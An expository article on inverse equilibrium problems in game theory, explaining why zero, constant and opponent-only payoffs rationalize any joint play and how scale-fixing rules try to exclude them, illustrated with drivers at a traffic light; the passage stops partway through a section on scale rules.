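# Trivial payoffs in inverse equilibrium problems: zero, constant and other degenerate explanations of joint play

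## Recovering payoffs from observed joint play

In game theory, an inverse equilibrium problem is the task of inferring what several interacting agents want from their behaviour, assuming that behaviour is an equilibrium, a state in which no agent can gain by changing only their own conduct. Game theorists more often assume what the agents want and work out how they will act. The inverse problem arises when people can observe behaviour but not preferences, as with drivers, bidders in an auction or firms in an electricity market. A flaw in the problem is that "they do not care" is always a correct answer, because agents who do not care how anything turns out are in equilibrium whatever they do. Researchers call such answers trivial or degenerate and have proposed many ways to exclude them.

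### Games, joint play and equilibrium

A game consists of players, a set of actions for each player, and payoffs. The payoff uᵢ(a) is a number for how much player i values the outcome when everybody's actions form the combination a. It covers whatever the player cares about, such as money, safety or somebody else's comfort. Player i controls only their own action in a, and a₋ᵢ denotes the actions of all the other players.

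Joint play, written σ, is the probability distribution over combinations of the players' actions, where σ(a) is how often combination a occurs. It contains more information than how often each player takes each action. Two drivers who each go 40% of the time might collide often or never, depending on how their choices are correlated.

Correlated equilibrium is the equilibrium notion that best fits joint play. Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, explains it in terms of suggested actions. Chance draws a combination of actions from σ, and each player learns only their own action, which serves as a suggestion. The joint play is a correlated equilibrium if no player, knowing only their own suggestion, expects to gain by doing something else while the others follow theirs.

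Turning this into an inequality takes two steps. Suppose player i's part is the action x. Since the parts may hang together, x is evidence about the others: the probability that they are playing a₋ᵢ is now σ(x, a₋ᵢ) divided by the total probability of x. With these probabilities the player can compare the expected payoff of x with that of any alternative y, and equilibrium requires that x do at least as well. Multiplying both sides by the total probability of x removes the division and leaves

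Gᵢ(x→y) = Σ σ(x, a₋ᵢ) · [uᵢ(x, a₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(y, a₋ᵢ)] ≥ 0,

where the sum runs over everything the others might do. The quantity Gᵢ(x→y) is an obedience gain: what player i expects to lose by switching from the recommended action x to y, weighted by how often x comes up. So a correlated equilibrium is joint play in which every obedience gain is at least zero. A player with m actions has m(m − 1) obedience gains, one for each ordered pair of different actions, and only that player's own payoffs enter them.

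The term "obedient" comes from *Information Design, Bayesian Persuasion, and Bayes Correlated Equilibrium* (Bergemann and Morris, 2016), which applies it to a rule for giving recommendations if the people who receive them always have an incentive to follow. Computer scientists tend to reverse the sign of the same quantity and call it regret. For example, *Computational Rationalization* (Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell, 2011) measures how much a player would benefit from replacing x with y whenever x comes up. In a correlated equilibrium, that benefit is never positive.

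A Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium in which the players choose independently, as Kuleshov and Schrijvers (2016) describe it in *Inverse Game Theory*. In that case, σ(a) is the product of the players' separate probabilities, and a player's own part of the draw gives no information about the others' parts.

Aumann's theorem gives one reason to expect real behaviour to satisfy the inequalities. If every player maximizes expected payoff given what they know, and the players' beliefs differ only because their information differs, then their joint play, as an outside observer would describe it, is a correlated equilibrium. The theorem doesn't assume that players know one another's strategies, the assumption that makes Nash equilibrium hard to justify. But the condition on beliefs, which economists call the common prior assumption, is substantial, and two people who simply disagree about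 the odds violate it. Kuleshov and Schrijvers mention learning as a second reason, since players who adjust their behaviour over many rounds of the same game can arrive at a correlated equilibrium without anybody planning it.

### The inverse problem

Given the payoffs, one can solve the inequalities for σ. In the inverse problem, the observer knows σ and looks for the payoffs. Payoffs rationalize the joint play if every obedience gain calculated from them and σ with the formula above is zero or more.

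Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, studied an earlier, single-agent version of the problem. They characterized all the reward functions that make a decision-maker's behaviour optimal. This optimality criterion can't be applied unchanged to several players, because each player's best action depends on what the others do. Waugh and colleagues, who named the inverse equilibrium problem, therefore used regret instead. *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games* (Barbara, Poiani and colleagues, 2026) studies the problem for Nash equilibria and seeks the entire set of payoffs that fit, leaving users of the result to choose among them.

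Finding payoffs that fit observed play σ is a linear program, which fast general methods can solve. This is because the obedience gain, which is linear in σ for fixed payoffs, is also linear in the payoffs for fixed σ, a symmetry that Kuleshov and Schrijvers point out. They also prove that the problem stays tractable with many players, as long as a few parameters describe the payoffs and the observer knows the structure of the game. In these games, explaining an observed Nash equilibrium is easy, although computing a Nash equilibrium is hard even with two players.

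*Efficiently characterizing games consistent with perturbed equilibrium observations* (2016) assumes that an observer sees the whole distribution σ but none of the payoffs, on the ground that the players may repeat the same equilibrium for a long time. A finite record gives only an estimate of σ, which will usually be only an approximate equilibrium under the players' true payoffs. Sampling error makes the inverse problem harder, but trivial payoffs arise even when the observer knows σ exactly, so the example below takes σ as exact.

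People recover payoffs mostly to use them for something else. One use is prediction from a short record. Seven drivers with four routes each can produce 16,384 combinations, too many to tabulate from a few days of traffic, but those days might be enough to estimate a handful of numbers for how much drivers dislike delay. Another use is transfer to a changed game, which Waugh and colleagues treat as a principal reason for estimating payoffs. If the city builds a new highway, the old route frequencies no longer apply, but the drivers' dislike of delay presumably does. A third use is designing rules. Kuleshov and Schrijvers imagine markets that adapt their rules after learning what their users want, and Feik, Pinson and Paccagnan (2026), in *Suboptimality Loss for Inverse Learning from Imperfect Equilibria*, have traffic routing and electricity markets in mind. An and Du (2026), in *DIML*, instead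 infer an institution's hidden payout rule, such as an advertising platform's, from the way participants behave, so that a regulator could audit it. Transfer and design both require payoffs that are right about situations nobody has observed yet, which is much harder than fitting the record.

### Two drivers at a crossing

Two drivers approach a crossing on different roads. Each can Go or Stop, and a traffic light advises them. This is a standard illustration of correlated equilibrium. *Inverse Learning in 2×2 Games* (Aguirre Salazar, Moatemri and Tatarenko, 2026) also uses crossings as a test case for inverse methods, estimating payoffs from a computer simulation without lights, where drivers yield or proceed. In the traffic-light example used from here on, an observer has recorded the following joint play.

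| | Driver 2 goes | Driver 2 stops |
|---|---|---|
| Driver 1 goes | 0 | 0.4 |
| Driver 1 stops | 0.4 | 0.2 |

A traffic light gives each of two drivers green 40% of the time and shows both red the remaining 20%, and both drivers always obey. No payoffs could make this a Nash equilibrium. Each driver goes with probability 0.4, so if they chose independently, as Nash equilibrium requires, both would go 16% of the time, but this never happens in the observed play. Roth (2017), in *Correlated Equilibria*, makes the same point about a light that always gives green to exactly one driver. Independent choices cannot produce that pattern, however sensible it is.

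Write a driver's payoff with their own action first, so that u(Go, Stop) is what a driver gets by going while the other stops. Two differences matter:

p = u(Stop, Go) − u(Go, Go), the gain from stopping when the other goes;

q = u(Go, Stop) − u(Stop, Stop), the gain from going when the other stops.

Roughly, p is the value of avoiding a crash and q is the value of not waiting at an empty crossing. Each driver has four payoffs, but only these two differences matter, because an obedience gain always compares Go with Stop with the other driver's action held fixed. For simplicity, let both drivers have the same p and q. If their values differed, each driver's pair would have to satisfy the same inequalities separately, because the table is symmetric.

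Take a driver with a green light. The other driver certainly has red, since σ(Go, Go) = 0. Obeying instead of stopping gains q in the 40% of cases where this happens, and the obedience gain is

G(Go→Stop) = 0.4q − 0 · p = 0.4q ≥ 0, which means q ≥ 0.

A driver with a red light knows less. Red comes up 60% of the time, in 40% with the other driver going and in 20% with the other driver stopped as well. Given red, then, the other car is moving with probability 2/3 and standing with probability 1/3. Stopping gains p in the first case and forgoes q in the second:

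G(Stop→Go) = 0.4p − 0.2q ≥ 0, which means q ≤ 2p.

Together the two conditions are

0 ≤ q ≤ 2p.

The 2 is the ratio 0.4/0.2, since a driver on red faces a moving car twice as often as a standing one. If the light showed red to both drivers more often, running it would be more tempting and the bound would be tighter. In an example of Aumann's with this structure, the three safe combinations each have probability 1/3, and the same calculation gives q ≤ p.

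These conditions do exclude some drivers. Suppose p = 1 and q = 3, so that waiting at an empty crossing is three times as bad as a crash. On red, such a driver would expect to gain 3 · 1/3 − 1 · 2/3 = 1/3 by going, so would not have stopped. The conditions also exclude negative q, because a driver who preferred waiting at an empty crossing would not go on green.

Many different payoffs still fit the recorded play, and the differences matter. In Aumann's example a driver gets 6 if both stop, 0 if both go, 7 for going while the other stops and 2 for stopping while the other goes, so p = 2 and q = 1. In Roth's traffic-light game stopping always gives 0, while going gives 1 if the other stops and −100 if both go, so p = 100 and q = 1. Both pairs satisfy 0 ≤ q ≤ 2p. If the light fails, the drivers have to choose independently. In the symmetric equilibrium, each stops with probability p/(p + q),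 which leaves the other indifferent between Go and Stop. With Aumann's payoffs that probability is 2/3, and both drivers go in one meeting out of nine. With Roth's it is 100/101, and both go about once in ten thousand meetings. An engineer deciding whether the light needs a backup generator would like to know which payoffs are closer to the truth, but can't tell from the recorded play.

The payoffs p = q = 0 are a worse candidate than either. They satisfy 0 ≤ q ≤ 2p and make both obedience gains zero. A driver with these payoffs minds neither the crash nor the wait, so has no reason to disobey the light. If the light fails, p/(p + q) becomes 0/0 and every probability of stopping is an equilibrium, including the one where both drivers always go. The obedience gains are zero whatever numbers are in the table. Kuleshov and Schrijvers suggest that experimenters test a model of behaviour by checking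 whether any payoffs are consistent with the data, but no data could fail that test as long as zero payoffs count.

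## Why indifferent players make any behaviour an equilibrium

Zero payoffs pass every test at the crossing because an obedience gain depends only on how a player's payoff changes with their own action. If a player's action never changes their payoff, every term of Gᵢ(x→y) is zero, so the sum is zero whatever the probabilities in σ.

A payoff of 0 or 7 for every outcome has this property, but so can the payoff of a player who cares strongly about the outcome. Suppose a driver gets −100 whenever the other driver goes and 0 whenever the other stops, regardless of their own action. This driver badly wants the other to stop, yet p = −100 − (−100) = 0 and q = 0 − 0 = 0. Such payoffs are opponent-only payoffs and have the form uᵢ(a) = c(a₋ᵢ), where c can be any function of the others' actions. Zero and constant payoffs are special cases. *Simple Characterizations of Potential Games and Zero-sum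 Games* (2016) calls games of this kind "passive".

A player's opposed motives can cancel out, leaving a payoff that depends only on the opponent's action. Tang and Xu (2025) found such a case by accident in *AI Plays?*. They modelled a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, between two friends who feel guilty about betrayal. Betraying raises a player's payoff by 1, from 3 to 4 if the other is loyal and from 0 to 1 if not, while guilt subtracts 1. When the two motives have equal weights of 1/2, each friend gets 3/2 if the other is loyal and 0 if the other betrays, whatever they do themselves. Every combination of actions, including every random mixture, is then an equilibrium. Tang and Xu call such games "Easy Games".

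### Only opponent-only payoffs fit everything

Are there other payoffs that fit every possible joint play? There are not, and the proof is short. Take payoffs that rationalize every joint play, any two actions x and y of player i, and any one combination a₋ᵢ of the others' actions. First let σ put all its probability on (x, a₋ᵢ). The sum in the obedience gain shrinks to a single term, and equilibrium requires

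Gᵢ(x→y) = uᵢ(x, a₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(y, a₋ᵢ) ≥ 0.

Now let σ put all its probability on (y, a₋ᵢ), which differs only in player i's own action. The payoffs rationalize this play too, so

Gᵢ(y→x) = uᵢ(y, a₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(x, a₋ᵢ) ≥ 0.

Both inequalities hold only if uᵢ(x, a₋ᵢ) = uᵢ(y, a₋ᵢ). Since x, y and a₋ᵢ were arbitrary, player i's own action never affects their payoff. The degenerate payoffs are therefore exactly the opponent-only payoffs.

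At the crossing, play in which both drivers always go is an equilibrium only if −p ≥ 0. If one driver always stops while the other goes, the driver who stops has no reason to switch only if p ≥ 0. Both plays can therefore be equilibria under the same payoffs only if p = 0. The same argument with the other driver stopping gives q = 0. Neither driver randomizes in any of these plays, so each could also be a Nash equilibrium, and the result holds for inverse problems that assume Nash play.

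*Combinatorics of Correlated Equilibria* (Brandenburg, Hollering and Portakal, 2022) makes the same distinction, calling a game non-trivial if at least one player can change their own payoff by switching actions. The definition is needed for a theorem that, in a non-trivial game, the Nash equilibria lie on the boundary of the set of correlated equilibria if that set has full dimension. The theorem fails for trivial games, where every probability distribution is a correlated equilibrium and Nash equilibria can lie in the interior of the set. For the inverse problem, however, one has to check each player separately, because a game with one indifferent player is still non-trivial by this definition if the other player is not indifferent, and the indifferent player's payoffs still explain nothing.

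Indifference at the observed play is a weaker condition than degeneracy. In the equilibrium at a failed light, a driver with Roth's payoffs is indifferent between going and stopping, so both obedience gains are zero, even though the driver strongly prefers not to crash. Draisma, Hoyer and Portakal (2026) give the general reason in *On the dimensions of correlated equilibrium polytopes of generic games*. If a player has the same beliefs about the others after being told x as after being told y, each action must be at least as good as the other under those beliefs, so both gains are zero. In a Nash equilibrium, where players choose independently, this applies to every pair of actions the player uses. Barbara and colleagues therefore split the Nash condition into equalities for the actions a player uses and inequalities for the rest.

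When the light works, indifference and degeneracy do coincide at the crossing, because green and red lead to different beliefs. Setting both gains to zero gives 0.4q = 0 and 0.4p − 0.2q = 0, and the only solution is p = q = 0. This depends on having only two unknowns. If the other driver could also turn off before the crossing, there would be a third payoff difference, and two equations could not force all three to zero.

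### Counting the degenerate directions

Player i's payoffs form a table with a row for each of their own m actions and a column for each of the M combinations of the others' actions. The table has mM entries, so the space of possible payoffs has mM dimensions. Opponent-only payoffs are constant down each column, so they account for M of these dimensions. The remaining (m − 1)M describe how the player's payoff changes when they switch actions while the others' actions stay fixed, and only these affect equilibrium.

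A driver at the crossing has a 2-by-2 payoff table, so two of its four dimensions are degenerate and the other two are p and q. Constant payoffs account for only one of the degenerate dimensions. The other covers drivers who care whether the other driver goes, but whose own choice makes no difference to their payoff.

The degenerate share of a player's table is always 1/m, but the number of degenerate dimensions can be large. In the earlier example with seven drivers and four routes, each driver's table has 16,384 entries, and 4,096 of its dimensions are degenerate. Excluding only the constant payoffs removes one of these dimensions and leaves 4,095.

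Counting payoff differences can also overstate how many dimensions remain outside the degenerate ones. Brandenburg and colleagues rewrite the equilibrium inequalities with one variable for every difference between the payoffs of two of a player's own actions. Four routes make six pairs, which gives 24,576 differences per driver, more than the number of payoffs. Many of these are redundant, because the difference between routes A and C is the sum of the differences between A and B and between B and C. Only three differences per column are independent, or 12,288 in all. Adding the 4,096 degenerate dimensions gives 16,384, the number of payoffs in the driver's full table.

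### The fitting set is a cone

Obedience gains are linear in the payoffs, so the fitting set is a convex cone, meaning that it is closed under positive scaling and addition. If payoffs u fit the observed play, so do the payoffs 5u, because every gain becomes five times as large. If u and v both fit, so does u + v, because their gains add. The cone always contains the opponent-only payoffs, and adding one of them to u leaves every gain unchanged.

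For the crossing, if p is plotted on the horizontal axis and q on the vertical, the condition 0 ≤ q ≤ 2p describes a wedge with its tip at the origin, bounded below by the horizontal axis and above by the line q = 2p. The drawing omits the payoff table's other two dimensions, so each point of the wedge represents a plane of tables with the same p and q. The plane at the tip consists of the degenerate tables.

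A ban on exactly degenerate payoffs, such as those at the tip, would still allow others arbitrarily close to them. Aumann's pair p = 2, q = 1 lies inside the wedge, and so do p = 0.002, q = 0.001 and every smaller positive pair in the same proportion. A program that searched for the smallest payoffs consistent with the play would therefore keep moving towards the tip.

More data doesn't rule out indifference either. Suppose the city reprograms the light so that each driver gets green 30% of the time and both get red the remaining 40%, and the same drivers still obey. The second record requires 0.3p − 0.4q ≥ 0, or q ≤ 0.75p. The wedge becomes narrower but still includes its tip, p = q = 0. If a third record then shows both drivers always going, it requires p ≤ 0, and the three records together leave only p = q = 0. The observer therefore concludes that the drivers never cared, although one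 might have hoped that contradictory records would lead to the answer "no payoffs fit".

*Game Transformations That Preserve Nash Equilibria or Best Response Sets* (Tewolde, 2021) considers transformations that rewrite each entry of each player's payoff table by its own rule. The only ones that leave the Nash equilibria unchanged in every game multiply each player's payoffs by a positive number, which may differ between players, and add opponent-only payoffs. For example, a transformation could multiply a player's payoffs by 5 and then add $10 wherever the opponent plays their third strategy. The more familiar version of this result, which Brandenburg and colleagues prove for correlated equilibria, adds a single constant per player, so it covers only one of the degenerate dimensions.

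Tewolde's result also implies that the multiplier must be the same in every column. The crossing shows why. Multiplying Aumann's p by 50 and leaving q unchanged gives Roth's pair, p = 100 and q = 1. A driver who knew what the other was about to do would behave the same under either pair, but a driver who had to guess, as at a failed light, would not.

### The nonstrategic component

*Flows and Decompositions of Games* (Candogan, Menache and colleagues, 2010) gives a name to the part of each player's payoff that depends only on the opponents' actions. The paper starts from pairwise comparisons, which are the changes in a player's payoff when that player alone switches actions. Nash and correlated equilibria depend only on these comparisons, so two games with the same comparisons have the same equilibria.

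Their example is the "battle of the sexes", in which two people want to go out together but prefer different events, O and F. The row player gets 3 if both choose O, 2 if both choose F, and 0 if they choose different events. If the row player gets 1 extra whenever the column player chooses O, the row player's payoffs in that column rise from 3 and 0 to 4 and 1, and the difference is still 3. Both choosing O and both choosing F therefore remain equilibria, although the row player now gets more from the first.

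Candogan and colleagues then prove that every finite game is the sum of three parts in exactly one way. In the potential part, the players' incentives all follow from one shared objective. The harmonic part contains conflicts that go round in circles, as in rock-paper-scissors. The nonstrategic part is opponent-only, and a degenerate game has no other part. If the two drivers at the crossing may have different payoffs, the game contains eight numbers: four dimensions are nonstrategic, three potential and one harmonic. (With the same p and q for both drivers, the harmonic part is zero.)

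Averaging each column gives the nonstrategic part of a player's payoffs. In Aumann's example, a driver facing a moving car gets 0 for going and 2 for stopping, an average of 1. Facing a stopped car, the driver gets 7 for going and 6 for stopping, an average of 6.5. Subtracting the averages leaves −1 and +1 in one column and +0.5 and −0.5 in the other, so p is still 2 and q is still 1. The averages show that this driver is on average 5.5 better off when the other driver stops. No amount of observed play could reveal that number, though it would matter to anyone judging how well the crossing serves its users.

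### How researchers have stated the problem

Papers on inverse games usually mention the zero solution near the beginning. Waugh and colleagues call the problem "fundamentally ill-posed" and make two complaints. First, many reward functions can make behaviour look rational, with the all-zero function as the extreme case, a point they credit to Ng and Russell. Second, once the trivial functions are excluded, there may be none left that fit, because real agents make mistakes and the model of their surroundings is only approximate. A degenerate answer could still be the true one, and they admit that if agents really are unmotivated, there is little hope of predicting them in a new game.

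Kuleshov and Schrijvers address both zero payoffs and the freedom to rescale by requiring the numbers that describe a player's payoffs to add up to one. All-zero payoffs fail this condition, but constant payoffs can satisfy it, as the paper acknowledges a few pages later for graphical games, in which a player's payoff depends only on their own action and their neighbours' actions in a network. At the crossing, a driver who gets 1/4 from each of the four outcomes satisfies the condition and still has p = q = 0. Kuleshov and Schrijvers also suggest choosing, from the payoffs that fit, those that maximize or minimize some additional criterion.

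*Efficient Inverse Multiagent Learning* (Goktas, Greenwald and colleagues, 2024) describes "spurious solutions" such as constant payoffs, under which any behaviour is a Nash equilibrium. Its method searches for payoff parameters that minimize the total amount the players could gain by deviating from their observed behaviour. That total is never negative, and degenerate payoffs make it zero, so a search over all possible payoffs could return them because the objective doesn't rule them out. Goktas and colleagues therefore assume a known family of payoff functions with unknown parameters, which helps only if the family has no degenerate members.

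Barbara and colleagues treat the zero payoff table as an example of unidentifiability, meaning that several payoff functions can explain the same play. They limit every payoff to the range from −1 to 1, which prevents unlimited rescaling but still allows the zero table. They keep it deliberately because they want to estimate every payoff function that fits.

Economists who study consumers met the same difficulty decades earlier. Their data record which bundle of goods somebody bought at which prices. A utility function explains these purchases if the consumer could never have afforded a bundle with higher utility than the one they chose. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024) point out in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* that a constant utility function therefore explains any purchases. The most common remedy, according to *Empirical Welfare Economics* (2021), is local non-satiation,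 which requires every neighbourhood of a bundle, however small, to contain another bundle that the consumer strictly prefers. This rules out much more than constant utility, as it must, because a utility of 0 for everything the consumer could ever afford and 1 for everything else also fits all purchases. Under non-satiation, a bundle that cost strictly less than the chosen one must be strictly worse, since something slightly different and better was also within budget. Purchases can then be inconsistent, for example if somebody buys x when y is strictly cheaper and later buys y when x is affordable. Afriat proved in 1967, and Varian again in 1982, that if the data contain no such cycle, of any length, some continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility function fits them. Games have no obvious counterpart to non-satiation, because going isn't more of anything than stopping, so an observer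 could not use the condition to infer which action must be strictly worse.

### Three different troubles

Degenerate payoffs, unknown scale and the number of payoffs that fit are separate problems that differ in severity, though the passages above tend to treat them as one. Here are four pairs of payoffs that fit the crossing record, with what each implies about the symmetric equilibrium if the light fails.

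| p (value of avoiding a crash) | q (value of not waiting) | Probability that a driver stops |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | anything from 0 to 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 2/3 |
| 20 | 10 | 2/3 |
| 100 | 1 | 100/101 |

The degenerate payoffs p = q = 0 give no prediction. The pairs (2, 1) and (20, 10) differ only in scale, which is unknown but doesn't matter here because the prediction depends only on the ratio of p to q. The real disagreement is between Aumann's pair, (2, 1), and Roth's, (100, 1), which both describe drivers with definite preferences.

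Solving one of these problems can leave others unsolved. Requiring p = 1 would fix the scale and exclude degenerate payoffs, but q could still be anything from 0 to 2. Goktas and colleagues say explicitly that they do not try to recover the true parameters. That would require a one-to-one match between parameters and equilibria, which they note is missing even in games with a single Nash equilibrium.

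If the payoff table is completely free, some non-degenerate payoffs always fit, however odd the play. This follows from a construction by Draisma and colleagues, which takes any payoffs that fit a given joint play and changes them, by as little as one likes, so that the play still fits and a player told to play x strictly prefers it to every action y that would come with different beliefs about the others. The construction can start from zero payoffs, since they fit every play. Where all of a player's actions come with the same beliefs, the player cannot strictly prefer one action in use to another, but non-degenerate payoffs still exist as long as the others have at least two combinations of actions. Roth's payoffs at the failed light are an example.

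So even with degenerate payoffs banned, a single joint play would always pass the test of a model that Kuleshov and Schrijvers propose, which is to check whether any payoffs fit. Suppose two drivers at a crossing both go half the time, and crash, and both stop the other half. Let each driver get 1 for doing the same as the other and −1 for doing something different. Then p = q = −2, both obedience gains equal 1, and the crashes are an equilibrium among people who like to match. We recognise this explanation as absurd from outside knowledge about drivers. An observer who uses that knowledge to insist that nobody prefers crashing to stopping, or waiting at an empty crossing to going, requires p ≥ 0 and q ≥ 0. But the recorded play is an equilibrium only if p ≤ 0 and q ≤ 0. Only payoffs with p = q = 0 meet both requirements, and excluding those leaves none, which is the situation Waugh and colleagues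 warn about.

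## Fixing the scale of payoffs

Often no sensible payoffs exactly fit the recorded play of real players, because people make mistakes and observers measure imperfectly. Researchers usually look instead for the payoffs that fit best, meaning those under which the players have the least regret. But if all payoffs are zero, the players have no regret, so no other payoffs can fit better. To get a different answer, the observer has to keep the payoffs from shrinking to zero, and researchers have several rules for doing so.

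### Why least regret selects zero

Suppose a driver's payoff is w times the minutes saved, where the weight w is unknown. One day the driver takes a route that saves 5 minutes compared with the alternative, and another day a route that loses 1 minute. If w is positive, the driver has no regret on the first day and a regret of w on the second. If w is negative, the driver prefers slower routes, so the regret is 5|w| on the first day and zero on the second. The average regret is 0.5w for positive w and 2.5|w| for negative w, and it is zero only when w = 0.

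A more natural reading is that the driver wants to save time and once made a small mistake. An observer who requires |w| = 1 gets this answer, because w = 1 has an average regret of 0.5 and w = −1 has 2.5. Without that condition, w = 0.01 would count as a better fit than w = 1, with a regret of 0.005, although both weights imply the same choices.

The same thing happens in games. Feik and colleagues measure misfit by a "suboptimality loss". For each player, they hold the others' actions at their observed values, find the player's best action and calculate how much it would have added to the player's payoff. They then add up these gains:

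ℓ(θ) = Σᵢ max over xᵢ of [Uᵢ(xᵢ, x̂₋ᵢ; θ) − Uᵢ(x̂; θ)],

where x̂ is the observed play, θ is the list of weights and Uᵢ is player i's payoff. With several observations, they take the average. If payoffs are weighted sums of features, multiplying all the weights by c multiplies every bracket by c, so ℓ(cθ) = cℓ(θ) for any c ≥ 0. The loss is proportional to the size of the weights, and c = 0 makes it zero.

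When some non-zero weights fit the data exactly, zero only ties with them. When none do, zero is the unique minimum, so the collapse is certain in the cases where an observer most needs a best fit. Penalizing large weights, a common precaution in machine learning, makes it worse. Zattoni Scroccaro, Atasoy and Mohajerin Esfahani (2023), in *Learning in Inverse Optimization*, describe the usual objective for learning what a single decision-maker wants as a loss plus such a penalty. If the loss is plain regret and the penalty is the length of the weight vector, zero minimizes both terms. (Their own loss also requires a gap between the observed action and its alternatives, which is a margin and sets a scale of its own.)

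Tolerances have the same weakness, because a tolerance ε has no meaning until the scale of payoffs is fixed. Bertsimas, Gupta and Paschalidis (2013), in *Data-Driven Estimation in Equilibrium using Inverse Optimization*, work with approximate equilibria, in which each player gets within ε of their best available payoff. On the slow day, the driver with w = 1 misses the best payoff by 1 and the driver with w = 0.01 misses it by 0.01, so with ε = 0.05 we would reject the first weight and accept the second.

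### What each rule excludes

The fitting set is a cone, and a scale rule is meant to keep one non-zero point on each ray from its tip. More data of the same kind won't show which point on a ray is the true one. According to *Learning to Recommend in Unknown Games* (Alanqary, Baba and colleagues, 2026), even if players respond noisily to a moderator's recommendations, the moderator can learn their payoffs only up to positive affine equivalence. This leaves the scale free, and with noisy players it is also easy to confuse the scale with the amount of noise.

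The choice of point on each ray is arbitrary, so a scale rule is harmless if it keeps a point on every ray, but most common rules miss some rays.

| Rule | Non-zero weights it excludes | Remaining set |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed length | none | not convex |
| One chosen weight equals 1 | those where that weight is zero or negative | convex |
| Weights sum to one | those whose sum is zero or negative | convex |
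| Non-negative weights sum to one | those with any negative weight | convex and bounded |

Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues fix the length of the weight vector, ‖θ‖ = 1, and point out that this loses no generality, because multiplying the weights by a positive number doesn't change the best choice. But the rule makes computation difficult, because methods for convex problems need the straight line between any two permitted points to stay inside the permitted set. With one weight, the only permitted points are 1 and −1, and their average is the forbidden zero. With two weights the set is a circle, and with more it is a sphere, so a line between two permitted points always leaves it. Relaxing the rule to ‖θ‖ ≤ 1 makes the set convex but permits zero again. One solution is to require the largest weight in absolute value to equal 1, and solve a separate convex problem for each weight and each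 sign. That takes two problems for the driver with one weight, and 32,768 for a driver with a free payoff table of 16,384 entries.

Fixing the length of the weight vector excludes zero weights but not all degenerate payoffs. If one of the features is the weather, a driver could have a weight of 1 on good weather and 0 on everything else, and the payoff would be the same whatever the driver did. Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues therefore also require that the features not be trivial.

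Setting one weight to 1 is simpler and makes the others easy to interpret, since each becomes a rate of exchange with the chosen feature. But the observer must be sure the player values this feature. At the crossing, setting p = 1 is safe because every non-degenerate solution of 0 ≤ q ≤ 2p has p > 0. Setting q = 1 instead would exclude a driver who wants to avoid a crash but doesn't mind waiting (p = 1, q = 0), even though that driver fits the record. It would also allow any p from 1/2 upwards.

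Whether a player's weights can be scaled to sum to 1 depends on how the observer describes the features. Suppose a driver has a weight of −2 on each minute of delay and −1 on each dollar of toll. These sum to −3, and no positive factor can turn that into 1. Dividing by −3 would give weights of 2/3 and 1/3, but these describe a driver who likes delays and tolls. The observer could instead measure minutes and dollars saved, which changes the weights to 2 and 1. This only works if the observer knows the signs in advance, and a player with weights of 1 and −1 can't satisfy the rule at any scale because the weights sum to zero.

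Feik and colleagues suggest non-negative weights that sum to one. The set of such weights is convenient for computation because it is convex and bounded and excludes zero. But the observer must know the direction of every preference. For the driver who cares only about minutes, the rule allows only w = 1, and would do so even if the driver took the slower route every day.

### When the weights are a whole payoff table

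Kuleshov and Schrijvers call their sum-to-one rule Condition 1. They apply it to many kinds of game, and its effect depends on what the weights represent.

In a congestion game, players choose sets of roads, and each road has one weight for each possible number of users. The payoffs are delays, so a driver who dislikes every delay has only negative weights, which Condition 1 excludes. The observer therefore has to enter the delays as positive numbers and reverse the equilibrium inequalities.

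If the weights are the entries of a full payoff table, Condition 1 excludes much less. Adding a suitable constant to every entry makes any table sum to one without changing the obedience gains, so Condition 1 permits every pair of p and q at every scale, including p = q = 0. Roth's traffic-light payoffs are 0, 0, 1 and −100, which sum to −99, so no positive factor makes them sum to one. But adding 25 to each entry gives 25, 25, 26 and −75, which do sum to one and leave p at 100 and q at 1. Aumann's payoffs, which sum to 15, pass if one subtracts 3.5 from each entry, and ten times those payoffs pass if one subtracts 37.25.

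Requiring non-negative entries as well does limit the scale. The two entries in each column then sum to at least the difference between them, so |p| + |q| can't exceed 1. At the crossing, this cuts the wedge of fitting payoffs down to a triangle that still includes the tip at p = q = 0.

In the authors' version of February 2016, Kuleshov and Schrijvers suggest a cure for the constant payoffs that pass Condition 1 in graphical games. Among the payoffs v that fit, they propose requiring v ≥ 0 and minimizing

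f(v) = Σ v log v

in order to maximize entropy, a measure of how evenly the total is spread. The trouble is that the most even way to spread a total of one over d outcomes is to give each of them 1/d. Because v log v is strictly convex, this uniform vector is the only minimum, and it fits the observed play because constant payoffs always do in these games. The solution to the proposed program is therefore the constant payoff function that it was meant to avoid.

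At the crossing, Σ v log v is −1.39 for the constant table and −0.99 for Aumann's payoffs divided by 15, so the program, which minimizes this sum, ranks the constant table higher. Maximizing the sum instead would favour uneven payoffs. It would give a driver 1 for stopping when the other goes and 0 otherwise, with p = 1 and q = 0. These payoffs aren't degenerate, but maximizing a convex function is hard in general, and there is little reason to think that the most uneven payoffs are the true ones.

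Another suggestion in the same paper is to minimize the sum of the absolute values of v to encourage sparsity, meaning many zero entries. Combined with Condition 1, this can't distinguish between non-negative payoffs, because their absolute values always sum to one, whether there is a single entry of 1 or four entries of 1/4.

The paper also states Condition 2, or "non-indifference", which requires that for at least one combination of the other players' actions, two of the player's own actions give different payoffs. This excludes only the degenerate payoffs. Kuleshov and Schrijvers use it to prove that inferring payoffs is computationally hard when the observer also doesn't know the structure of the game, such as which players affect one another.

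Condition 2 isn't convex, because it requires some difference to be non-zero but doesn't specify which. However, the observer can rescale any non-degenerate table so that one of its differences is 1 or −1, and can therefore solve one linear program for each choice of difference and sign. The crossing needs four programs, and only the two that set p = 1 or q = 1 have solutions. A driver in the game with seven drivers and four routes has 12,288 independent differences and would need 24,576 programs, which is tedious but feasible.

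### When no weights fit, the rule affects the answer

Two scale rules that keep the same rays lead to the same behaviour if some non-zero weights fit exactly, but can lead to different behaviour if none do. Minimizing the loss among weights of size 1 amounts to minimizing the loss divided by the size of the weights, so the answer then depends on how the observer measures size.

Suppose a driver once paid a $2 toll to save 10 minutes, and another time took a route 12 minutes slower to avoid a $1 toll. The first choice makes sense if an hour is worth at least $12 to the driver, and the second if it is worth at most $5. Assume that the driver values both time and money. One of the choices must then be a mistake, and the observer wants the value of time with the smallest total regret.

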